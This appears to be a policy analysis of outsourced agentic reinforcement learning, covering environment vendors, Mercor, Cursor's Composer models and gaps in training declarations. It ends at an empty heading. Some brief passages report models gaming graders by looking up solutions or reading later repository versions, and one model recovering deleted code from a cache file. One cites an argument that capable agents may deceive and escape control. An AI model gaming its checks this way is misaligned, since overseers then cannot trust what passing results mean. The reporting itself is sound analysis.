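# Outsourced agentic training: when training done by subsidiaries, contractors and data vendors counts as the developer's own

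## What is agentic training, and what would a declaration of it say?

Agentic training teaches an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks using tools, software or the web, such as fixing a bug in a company's code or finding the cheapest flat on a booking site. The model opens a file or a page and chooses its next action based on the result. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

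Agentic training is easy to divide among companies. A developer may buy practice tasks from a startup, rent machines from a cloud company and leave some of the training to a subsidiary, then release the model under its own name. For now this is mostly a commercial arrangement. It would become a legal problem if developers had to make a training declaration, a formal statement to an authority of how they trained a model, because someone would have to decide whose work the declaration should cover.

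The definition of agentic training is a little unclear. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, covers reinforcement learning for agents in changing environments. It leaves out reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, or that only raises its scores on fixed benchmarks. Developers can use the same algorithms for both the included and the excluded kinds of training, so a declaration would have to identify agentic training by what the model practised rather than by the algorithm used.

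### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and training startups for the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual set-up for training a model on a coding task. The environment is a simulated workplace, made up of the actions the model can take and everything that determines what those actions do. Here it is a code repository, frozen at a version in which some tests fail, with an operating system and tools for working on it. The task consists of an instruction to make the tests pass and a grader, here a program that runs the tests and checks the result.

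The model now attempts the task. It opens a file and reads the contents, edits a line, runs the tests, gets an error message, and continues in this way until it stops. The full record is called a trajectory. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) writes it as y = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T), where actions a alternate with observations o up to a last step T, and gives the whole sequence one reward based on whether the final answer is right. Some developers also score individual steps, as *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, points out.

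It is hard to tell from a single score whether an attempt was better than the model's usual work. Many training systems therefore use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model try the same task several times and compares the results. For example, if the model makes eight attempts and two pass the tests, those two score 1 and the other six score 0.

- The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25.
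- The successes lie 0.75 above the mean and the failures 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.
- Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A success gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73. A failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

*Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) uses this version of the formula, but also adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The eight advantages sum to zero, with two large positive values that push the model towards what worked and six small negative values that push it away from what did not. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

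The program then updates the weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) sets out the calculation. For each attempt, the program divides the attempt's probability under the weights it is now adjusting by its probability under the weights that produced it. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the weights to raise the average over the group. This makes successes more probable and failures less probable. The formula keeps the change small in two ways. It clips the ratio, so that moving far from 1 in the favoured direction brings no further gain, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The cycle then repeats with the slightly changed weights.

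If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had passed, every score would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would have learned nothing from them. Developers therefore pay for tasks of the right difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. A task that suits one model may be too easy to be useful for training a stronger one.

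Policy discussions tend to give the grader too little attention, even though whoever writes it decides, in practice, what counts as success in the model's training. When the grader gives a single score for the outcome, training reinforces every action in a passing attempt equally, including pointless and dishonest ones. One researcher told Barber and Denain of models that cheat by looking up the solution or by reading later versions of the repository that already contain the fix. If the grader passes such an attempt, the update reinforces cheating.

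### Imitation as the other route

A model can learn much the same skills without trial and error of its own. In supervised fine-tuning, a training program shows the model finished examples and adjusts the weights so that the model reproduces them. The examples can be trajectories in which another model or a person completed the task.

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at a task, with scores that differ enough to learn from, while fine-tuning can use a single good trajectory. Barber and Denain report that this makes fine-tuning the practical choice where good trajectories are easy to get but a reliable grader is not. One startup founder told them that labs behind the frontier lean towards fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get running.

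Developers also combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes ReTool, which first fine-tunes a model on synthetic trajectories of reasoning with code, then applies reinforcement learning with task success as the reward. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, treat the split between the two methods as something to optimise within a fixed budget.

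A rule that required developers to declare only reinforcement learning would miss a developer that bought another company's successful trajectories and trained on those. The reinforcement learning would have been done elsewhere, on a different model, and the developer would have received the results as a data file. The seller may not be able to tell the regulator how the data was used, because environment startups often do not know how customers use their products. Barber and Denain asked one founder about the balance between making example trajectories and doing reinforcement learning, and the founder thought the question would be pretty hard to answer.

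### The parts, and who can hold them

Wang and Ammanabrolu divide the design of agent training into environment, reward and policy (the model itself). A finer division helps in deciding who did what.

| Part | What it is | Can it sit in another company? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model | Yes, if the developer hands over a copy, which the recipient can then train further |
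| Computing power | The chips and machines that run the training | Yes. A cloud company can own them while its customer directs the run |
| Environment | The simulated workplace | Yes, and its builder need never see the weights |
| Tasks | Instructions and starting situations | Yes, again without the weights |
| Grader | The program, model or person that scores attempts | Yes. It needs the attempts or their results |
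| Generation of attempts | The model working through the tasks | Only with a recent copy of the weights, or a connection to a machine that holds one |
| Weight update | The calculation that changes the model | Only with the weights, the attempts and their scores |

The environment, the tasks and the grader are the easiest parts of agentic training to transfer from one company to another. According to Barber and Denain, an environment often arrives as a Docker container, a standard package of software that runs on any suitable machine, and sellers often supply tasks with it. A market of data vendors has developed to sell these parts.

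Generating attempts and updating weights are harder to separate. The ratio in the update compares the current weights with the ones that produced the attempt, which must not be too old. Two companies could split the work, but one would have to keep sending fresh weights and the other would have to keep returning trajectories throughout the run. It would be simpler for one company to do both jobs on rented machines, or to hand the whole model to a subsidiary and take it back after training.

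Who holds a model's weights is therefore a poor guide to who shaped the model. A vendor that wrote the tasks and graders may have influenced its behaviour more than the cloud company whose machines ran every update.

### What a training declaration is

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a technical precursor to this idea, in which a developer would report a "training transcript" to a verifier. The verifier could check the data, the settings of the run and the resulting models against agreed rules. The developer could first hand over only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that commit it to a particular transcript without disclosing the contents. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) defines the transcript, which includes the training data in order and the series of weight snapshots saved during training.

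Agentic reinforcement learning fits that form badly because the model produces much of the training data, in the form of its own trajectories, during the run. A declaration made beforehand would have to describe what will generate those trajectories: the starting weights, the environments, the tasks, the graders, and the algorithm with its settings. It would also need to list any trajectories the developer used for fine-tuning and their sources.

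An authority might want all this because, on one view, the danger lies in a particular kind of system, which governments can restrict while leaving the rest of AI alone. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal it. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build such agents. They also propose mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to build them.

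*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments favour "Tool AI" and reserve the strictest treatment for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can perform tasks of many steps without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Agentic training is the obvious way to give a system this ability. Developers could train a system strong in only one of the three properties without special permission. They would have to register a system strong in two with a national authority, and to get a safety and security plan approved before training one strong in all three. Systems that are narrow, or "passive" in the sense of being barely able to act without direct human control, could be exempt from the harshest liability rules.

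Sorting systems by ability is a weak approach because nobody can confidently predict, before a training run, what the model will be able to do after it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and regulate scale and method instead. Of the published proposals, their draft treaty comes closest to a training declaration. Before any training run above 10²² operations, a state would report all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computing involved. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. The draft does not single out agents, but it counts reinforcement learning algorithms among the methods it governs,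 so the body that keeps the list could leave an agentic training method off it.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British proposal drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would require ministers to make rules that stop fine-tuning, reinforcement and other training from rewarding certain skills. These include breaking into computer systems and acquiring money, when the system does either without meaningful human direction.

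The scheme described here is a composite of these texts. In it, a government permits tools and narrow systems, restricts autonomous general agents, and inspects declared recipes for agentic reinforcement learning. No such regime is in force anywhere. Existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require more general documentation from developers. The British bill reached Parliament in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*), and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and model reviews in place. Scher and colleagues say that the political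 will for their treaty does not yet exist.

The proposals disagree on whose training counts, and mostly they do not treat this as a separate problem. Aguirre counts computation regardless of where it took place or which company did it. For a fine-tuned model, this includes the original training, the preparation of the fine-tuning data, and the training of any larger model that supplied training examples. Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for every run by any entity in its jurisdiction. This covers subsidiaries and contractors, but it leaves open whether two companies' successive runs on the same model count as one run or two. If they count as two, each could be small enough to stay under the reporting threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would make developers hand over training data and details of the training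 on request, covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above a certain size. That may well include several companies for one model, and the bill does not indicate which of them must describe the training as a whole.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* mentions an easy way to fake a transcript, in which the developer claims that the run started from the same weights it ended with, so that there is no training to explain. Outsourcing can leave the same gap without a false statement. If a subsidiary trains the model as an agent and passes the finished weights to its parent, the parent can truthfully declare that it received those weights and trained them no further, and the declaration will omit the agentic training. The law therefore has to settle whose training the declaration must cover before an authority can judge a recipe.

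## Who builds the environments and data that train agents?

In late 2026, a developer can buy practice material for an agent from a small specialized startup or from a large data vendor that also supplies experts by the hour. It can also work with the company whose software the agent has to learn, or have its own staff build the material. Barber and Denain described these four sources early in the year. The same four are still the main ones, though the sums of money involved have grown considerably.

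### The suppliers

According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), more than 35 startups were selling environments by January. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some hire overseas developers to copy websites such as DoorDash, a food-delivery service, then sell the copies to AI labs, whose agents can practise ordering dinner on them. Others copy workplace software such as Slack, a chat service, or Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Most of these startups keep their environments private and sell them under exclusive contracts, but Prime Intellect publishes its environments for anyone to use.

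A very small startup can supply most of the leading labs. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, has nine employees. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that, according to chief executive Jerry Wu, four of the top five American labs with closed models are paying customers and annualised revenue has passed the middle of eight figures, so perhaps $50 million. If that is right, nine people are shaping how most of the leading American models learn finance. Wu also estimates that the complexity of his environments has to double every six to eight months for them to stay useful for training.

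People at the labs have put their own money into these suppliers. Individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in Halluminate, according to Wu. Insiders from the same three companies backed Bespoke Labs' $40 million round (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, joined a smaller round for Plato, a startup that simulates whole jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). These investors are individuals, so a search of the labs' shareholdings would not show the connection.

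The large vendors include Surge AI, Mercor, Turing, Handshake and Scale AI. They used to sell mostly hand-labelled data and now also sell environments. Shao reports that Scale AI wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. Scale AI was once among the labs' biggest suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, but several labs mostly stopped using it after Meta took a large stake, and its competitors took over that work.

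Handshake began as a website where American students look for their first job. Its AI business reached about $1 billion in annual revenue in little more than a year, while the student business it built over a decade brings in just over $200 million. These figures come from Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), which draws on a podcast interview with the chief executive, Garrett Lord. Handshake's advantage is a list of 30 million people and what they do for a living. Programmers leave a detailed public record of their work on code-sharing sites, but a petroleum engineer who combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next leaves almost none. To train an agent for that job, Handshake finds people who have done it, rebuilds the files and tools they use, and has them write tasks with standards for scoring the result.

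Software companies know their own products best, and several have partnerships with labs, such as Benchling with Anthropic for biology and Shopify and Stripe with OpenAI for shopping. Barber and Denain think these companies probably help build environments or tasks, but they do not know the terms. Google needs no partner for spreadsheets or documents because it owns products of both kinds. Some companies restrict access to their products. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site, and Google has made Gmail harder to scrape, which also makes it harder for others to build a convincing copy.

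### What an environment costs

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (younger developers such as Cursor), nine on calls and nine in writing. Most of the figures below come from this small group, and some of the prices people now quote from the study come from just one or two of them.

| What the developer buys | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
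| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| An unusually complex software task | About $20,000, rarely | A startup founder, among others |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| A supply contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter | A founder (seven figures or more) and a neolab researcher ($300,000 to $500,000) |
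| Exclusive use | About 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Two founders, independently |

Developers often spend more on using a task than on buying it. Mechanize, a startup that specialises in software engineering tasks, estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can waste more money than it cost. Bad environments are common. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone uses AI to quickly build buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

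A developer that doesn't pay the premium for exclusive use gets the environment for perhaps a quarter of the price, but the vendor can sell the same tasks and graders to the developer's competitors. Several companies' models may then have learned from the same material, and each developer would list it in its training declaration as an ordinary purchase.

There is no reliable figure for the size of the whole market. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on data overall. Among vendors, Mercor's revenue reached an annual pace of $2 billion in June, and Handshake's is at about $1 billion. Surge publishes no accounts. Kourabi and Patel put its revenue near $1 billion a year, while Forbes, as cited in Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖*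 (2026), put it at about $1.2 billion as early as 2024. Together these three vendors take in about $4 billion a year, but much of that pays for labelling, grading and testing that has little to do with agents. Computing is a far larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

Investors expect data companies to grow. Snorkel AI (2026), another such company, announced in September that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

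### What the vendor sees after delivery

Developers buy environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one environment startup guessed that the company gets perhaps 10 or 20 requests for that purpose for every request for a benchmark. The estimate covers only one company, but nothing else in the interviews contradicts it.

The split between reinforcement learning and imitation is much harder to see, even for the vendor. The main evidence is one founder who could not tell Barber and Denain how much use went to each, but the way labs handle environments makes this believable. According to Kourabi and Patel, a lab buys a copied website once and reuses it for later models. The lab also keeps the trajectories and logs from earlier runs and uses them in other stages of training, including mid-training, which comes between a model's general training and its final specialisation.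 An environment that a startup sold for reinforcement learning on one model can therefore supply imitation examples for another a year later, without a new order or any reason to tell the startup.

A vendor's records could confirm which environments it delivered, to whom and when, but only the developer's records could show which models trained on them and by which method.

### Mercor and its contractors

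Mercor, founded in 2023, has the best-documented finances of any vendor. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. These figures come from a document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*.

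Mercor passed on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Over six months, model developers paid it about $560 million and other customers paid about $55 million. About $410 million went to the lawyers, doctors and programmers who did the work, which left about $200 million for everything else. Dina (2026) points out in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the headline figure is gross revenue, which makes Mercor look larger than a software company with the same sales. Handshake similarly passes on 60 to 70% of its AI revenue to experts.

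By August Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). This roughly fits the financial document, since two-thirds of a $2 billion annual pace is about $3.7 million a day. The average is about $130 per contractor per day, but rates vary widely. In October, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a physicist and $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

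Mercor was once a subcontractor. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) recounts that it started by finding Indian engineers for American startups, then recruited more than a thousand engineers for frontier labs through Scale AI. During that time, there were two companies between the person writing a coding task and the lab whose model trained on it. Some of the engineers complained about payment and how the platform was run, and Mercor began selling directly to model companies.

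The contractors build whole tasks as well as labelling data. On some projects, a "writer" creates a task consisting of an instruction, any files the model needs and a rubric, which is a checklist for grading the answer. A "reviewer" then approves the task or sends it back. For fault-finding tasks that Mercor made with the coding company Cognition, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs for a single task and hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms in them. They also supplied chat messages, monitoring tools and an example repair. Either an expert or an AI program applies the rubric. Mercor told TIME that on one of its own benchmarks, the program's scores agreed with those of human reviewers 89% of the time.

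So a lawyer on an hourly contract may be writing the standard that teaches a frontier model what good legal analysis is, and may not know which model it is. Some projects run under code names, and Mercor does not formally tell contractors who the final customer is. One reason, according to 周, is to protect research secrets. As a result, an inspector who interviewed the contractors could learn a lot about the tasks but possibly nothing about the developer.

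Projects can also end without warning, as one code-named Musen, which involved Meta's short videos, did in November 2025. Contractors told Forbes that its Slack group once had more than 5,000 people, and that some who had earned $21 an hour were then invited to another project at $16. Mercor disputed the report, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, later said the company had told recruits the work was temporary.

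Mercor is trying to depend less on the labs. In July it agreed to buy Deeptune, an environment startup in which Foody had been an early investor. According to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. The same post announced $750 million of new funding in November at a valuation of $20 billion. The investors included Nvidia, already a major customer, and Salesforce, whose software is often copied by environment startups.

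Foody's plan is for ordinary companies to take an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and train it further using Mercor's data and tests. Mercor has told investors that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. The same forecast puts total revenue at nearly $69 billion that year, more than 30 times the pace of June 2026, so it is better read as a sales pitch. But if even a modest part of it comes true, many banks and manufacturers will be training their own agents, and a declaration rule written for five or six labs would have to cover them too.

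### Subcontracting in China

The most detailed account of a subcontracting chain concerns an order in Beijing. A leading model developer wanted 100,000 questions with answers on law, medicine and programming, and set aside 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan (about $7) an item. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work to regional data centres at 30 yuan an item. The centres kept half or more of that and passed the work to campus agents and the organisers of part-time work groups at 12 to 15 yuan. The students who wrote the answers got 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, or 3 to 6% of what the developer paid.

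Z Finance, which took the story from another Chinese outlet, adds that the developer could check only 3 to 5% of the items, so the contractors took great care over the first 5% and filled in the rest with automated scripts. This is a second-hand account of one order, and the order was for written answers, not environments or trajectories. Still, it shows how little a buyer may know about the material it has paid for. A declaration that named the main contractor would be accurate but would reveal almost nothing about where the data came from.

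Agent data sells for much more. Z Finance gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a real user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of complex work across several tools. Those prices make it very tempting to fake the data. Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on the later stages of model training, writes that most small data startups sell almost entirely synthetic data, which someone checks quickly at most. Many of them produce records of browser and computer use by running a large model on free personal accounts, at almost no cost.

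Some vendors resell the reasoning of other companies' models. They set up large numbers of accounts, use scripts to collect long chains of reasoning from the strongest foreign systems, tidy the format and sell the result as premium training data. The buyer's model then learns by imitating a competitor's model, though only the data company appears on the invoice.

Chinese developers have started to check each vendor's data by training small test models with and without it, and they permanently drop vendors whose data makes no difference. This identifies useless data, but it doesn't detect effective data that was improperly sourced.

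The Chinese market is still small. Z Finance puts the budget for high-end data at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. Investors seem unworried. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that the company had $30 million in orders. Kourabi and Patel believe that one American vendor, Surge, already sells to Chinese labs, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that another, Mercor, hopes to.

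### Why developers buy, and why some stop

The most obvious reason to outsource is staffing. A lab that needs 300 accountants for two months would otherwise have to find them, check their qualifications, pay them and then let them go. One founder told Barber and Denain that the large vendors' main selling point is that "they have the guys". Outsourcing also spares a lab's expensive engineers from copying websites, which is slow, routine programming.

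Kourabi and Patel think that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants many of them competing, so that prices fall and venture capital covers part of the cost. Anthropic is often a startup's first customer and sometimes advises on how to build the environments. They also believe it requires vendors in most fields to use particular software frameworks. A five-person startup that builds only for Anthropic, using its framework and advice, operates almost as one of its departments, even though it is legally a separate company.

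Some reasons for outsourcing are less respectable. A data buyer who has long worked with leading Chinese developers told Z Finance that firms with large approved budgets they can't spend on restricted chips buy data instead, because it can hardly make the results worse. The buyer also said that outside vendors act as a buffer for work on the edge of copyright and privacy law. Both claims come from one anonymous source, but if the second is true of even a few companies, those companies outsource partly to avoid knowing how their suppliers got the data. A rule that covered only what a developer knows would reward them for this.

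However, one founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Developers that do the work themselves avoid the vendor's margin, which at Mercor was 33% of revenue in the second quarter, but they must pay for the recruiting and management that the margin covers. They also keep their training priorities secret. A competitor that learned which tasks a lab was ordering could roughly predict what the lab's next model would be good at, which is why labs left Scale AI. For some subjects, especially AI research, the best experts already work at the lab.

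OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly since it launched. Coding tasks need the least outside help because software can produce them in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated method that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and ends with 21,336 usable tasks, each with tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

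According to 周, the lab's researchers usually keep control of the training goals, the most important tests and the data standards, while the vendor recruits workers and produces and checks the data. The split varies by project. Mercor offers an arrangement in which the customer controls the data, uses its own software and deals with the experts directly, while Mercor finds, screens and manages them. An expert on such a project could spend all their working hours on the lab's system, following the lab's instructions, while being hired by a different company.

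## How does training done by another company end up in a declared model?

Companies can divide agentic training in six main ways, each of which leaves the records in different places. In the table below, the declaring company is the legal entity that makes the training declaration, usually because it releases the model. The last column shows what that company could omit without making a false statement if the law required it to describe only its own work.

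| | Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the weight update | Where the records are | What a true declaration could omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A subsidiary or sister company trains the model | The subsidiary during training, then the declaring company too | The subsidiary | Tasks, graders and logs at the subsidiary | All the agentic training |
| 2 | A cloud company runs hosted training with the customer's environments | The cloud company's machines, and usually the customer | The cloud company, or the customer if it rents only the generation of attempts | Job logs at the cloud company, environments and settings at the customer | Everything that ran on rented machines |
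| 3 | A vendor supplies environments and graders only | The declaring company | The declaring company | Training logs at the declaring company, task drafts and instructions to experts at the vendor | Who decided what the graders reward, and why |
| 4 | A vendor trains its own model and sells the trajectories | Each company holds its own model | The vendor for its model, the declaring company for the fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning records at the vendor, a data file and a fine-tuning log at the buyer | The reinforcement learning that produced the skill |
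| 5 | A vendor trains a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and hands it back | The vendor during training, the declaring company before and after | The vendor | Nearly everything at the vendor, with a "before" and an "after" copy at the buyer | All the agentic training |
| 6 | A company builds its agent on another developer's base model | The base developer has the original, the declaring company its own version | Each company in turn | Each company has the records of its own stage | Any agentic training already in the base |

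Buying environments leaves the smallest gap in the declaring company's training record, because the company still runs the training and could hand over a nearly complete account of it. The gap is largest when somebody else updates the weights. One model can combine several arrangements, as Cursor's Composer 2 does.

### A subsidiary trains the model (arrangement 1)

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains models for it, became a SpaceX subsidiary in 2026, partway through a joint training programme. In April, Cursor announced that it would train on Colossus, the computing cluster of SpaceX's AI unit, because a shortage of computing had held it back. The two companies then trained Grok 4.5 together. When they released it, Peers still called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, for shares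 worth $60 billion according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.

Grok 4.6 had come out two days earlier, according to Cursor's announcement of the sale (Cursor, 2026). The companies also jointly trained its successor, Grok 4.7. Cursor was therefore an outside partner when the first two models came out and a wholly owned subsidiary when the third did, although presumably many of the same people did similar work on all three.

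According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included trillions of tokens (word fragments) of Cursor's data on how people and agents work with code, followed by reinforcement learning in environments for software and office work. Engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the environment. The announcement doesn't indicate which company ran which step, so outsiders can't use it to divide the training between the companies.

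It does admit that an old snapshot of Cursor's code got into the training data by mistake, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor could discover this because it had the data. A parent company with only the finished weights probably could not have found the problem.

If Cursor did all the reinforcement learning for a Grok model, SpaceX could truthfully declare that it had done none. Because Cursor is a wholly owned subsidiary, SpaceX could easily find out what happened by ordering it to hand over its records, but it would need a reason to ask.

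### Hosted training and a borrowed base model (arrangements 2 and 6)

Cursor was still an independent company when it released Composer 2, a model for software engineering, in March 2026. The launch material didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Dataconomy reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

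In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through the "hosted RL and inference platform" of Fireworks AI, a cloud company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

That wording makes it sound as if Fireworks AI carried out the reinforcement learning. But according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Fireworks ran the model to generate attempts and Cursor did the rest. Fireworks describes its part the same way. One cycle went roughly as follows.

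1. Cursor's training program chose coding tasks and opened an environment for each attempt on Anyrun, Cursor's own platform for running untrusted code.
2. Copies of the model on clusters in the United States and Europe, which Fireworks ran, chose the actions. The environments carried them out and returned the results.
3. Cursor scored the finished attempts for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. It added smaller rewards and penalties for matters such as coding style and careless use of tools.
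4. Cursor's training program updated the weights and uploaded the changes to shared cloud storage. For a model with about a trillion parameters, the compressed changes came to a few gigabytes.
5. The clusters downloaded the changes, rebuilt the new weights and carried on, sometimes switching to them halfway through an attempt.

This constant exchange looks cumbersome, but because each update changes the weights so little, it works across continents on ordinary cloud storage.

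According to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks RL Rollouts*, a customer can now keep its own training program and rent only the generation of attempts, as Cursor did, or have Fireworks run the whole training loop. A customer that chose the second option and declared only the training on its own machines would have nothing to declare, even if it had designed every environment and grader. Genspark, a smaller company that makes research agents, used Fireworks for reinforcement learning on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, and its technical chief credits Fireworks with better quality "in just four weeks".

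Cursor has the tasks, graders, scores and training code for Composer 2, which are the records that would matter most to an inspector. It also saved snapshots of environments during the run to restart attempts after a failure. Fireworks would have had logs of the jobs on its clusters, and it received each set of weight changes it needed to keep the model current. An inspector could in principle compare the two companies' records, if both had kept them.

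These records show things that the finished weights do not. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about the next model, describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code from it. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools, which it could use because it had the trajectories.

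#### How much of Composer 2 came from Moonshot?

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. By his figure, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, so Composer 2 is mostly Cursor's work when measured by computing. The test scores in the technical report are less clear about how much of the model is Cursor's work.

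| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | none given | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

Cursor's training added 25 points on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software problems in several programming languages, the training added 8.6 points to the score Cursor measured for Kimi, but less than one point to the score Kimi's developer reported. Kimi therefore already had much of the skill this test measures, and a company's share of the computing is a poor guide to its share of the resulting skill.

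Cursor could truthfully declare that it started from Kimi K2.5 and describe everything it did to the model. The declaration would still omit how Moonshot taught the model to use tools, because only Moonshot has those records. Moonshot may also have used an outside supplier. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that the American vendor Surge AI sold Moonshot environments that played a major role in improving another model, Kimi K2 Thinking. There is no evidence that Moonshot used the same environments for K2.5. If it did, Cursor may have built its product on a Chinese model without knowing that an American vendor's tasks had helped train it.

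Cursor was more open the second time. Composer 2.5, released in May, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and the announcement names it.

### Environments alone, or a finished checkpoint (arrangements 3 and 5)

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, which any customer can license. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, linked nine data companies to work for Chinese labs. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, citing two entrepreneurs who heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. That figure covers data labelling in general, so the share spent on environments is unknown.

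A customer's declaration could name every environment the customer bought and still reveal very little about how the vendor's experts decided what counts as good work.

#### Mercor trains a model itself

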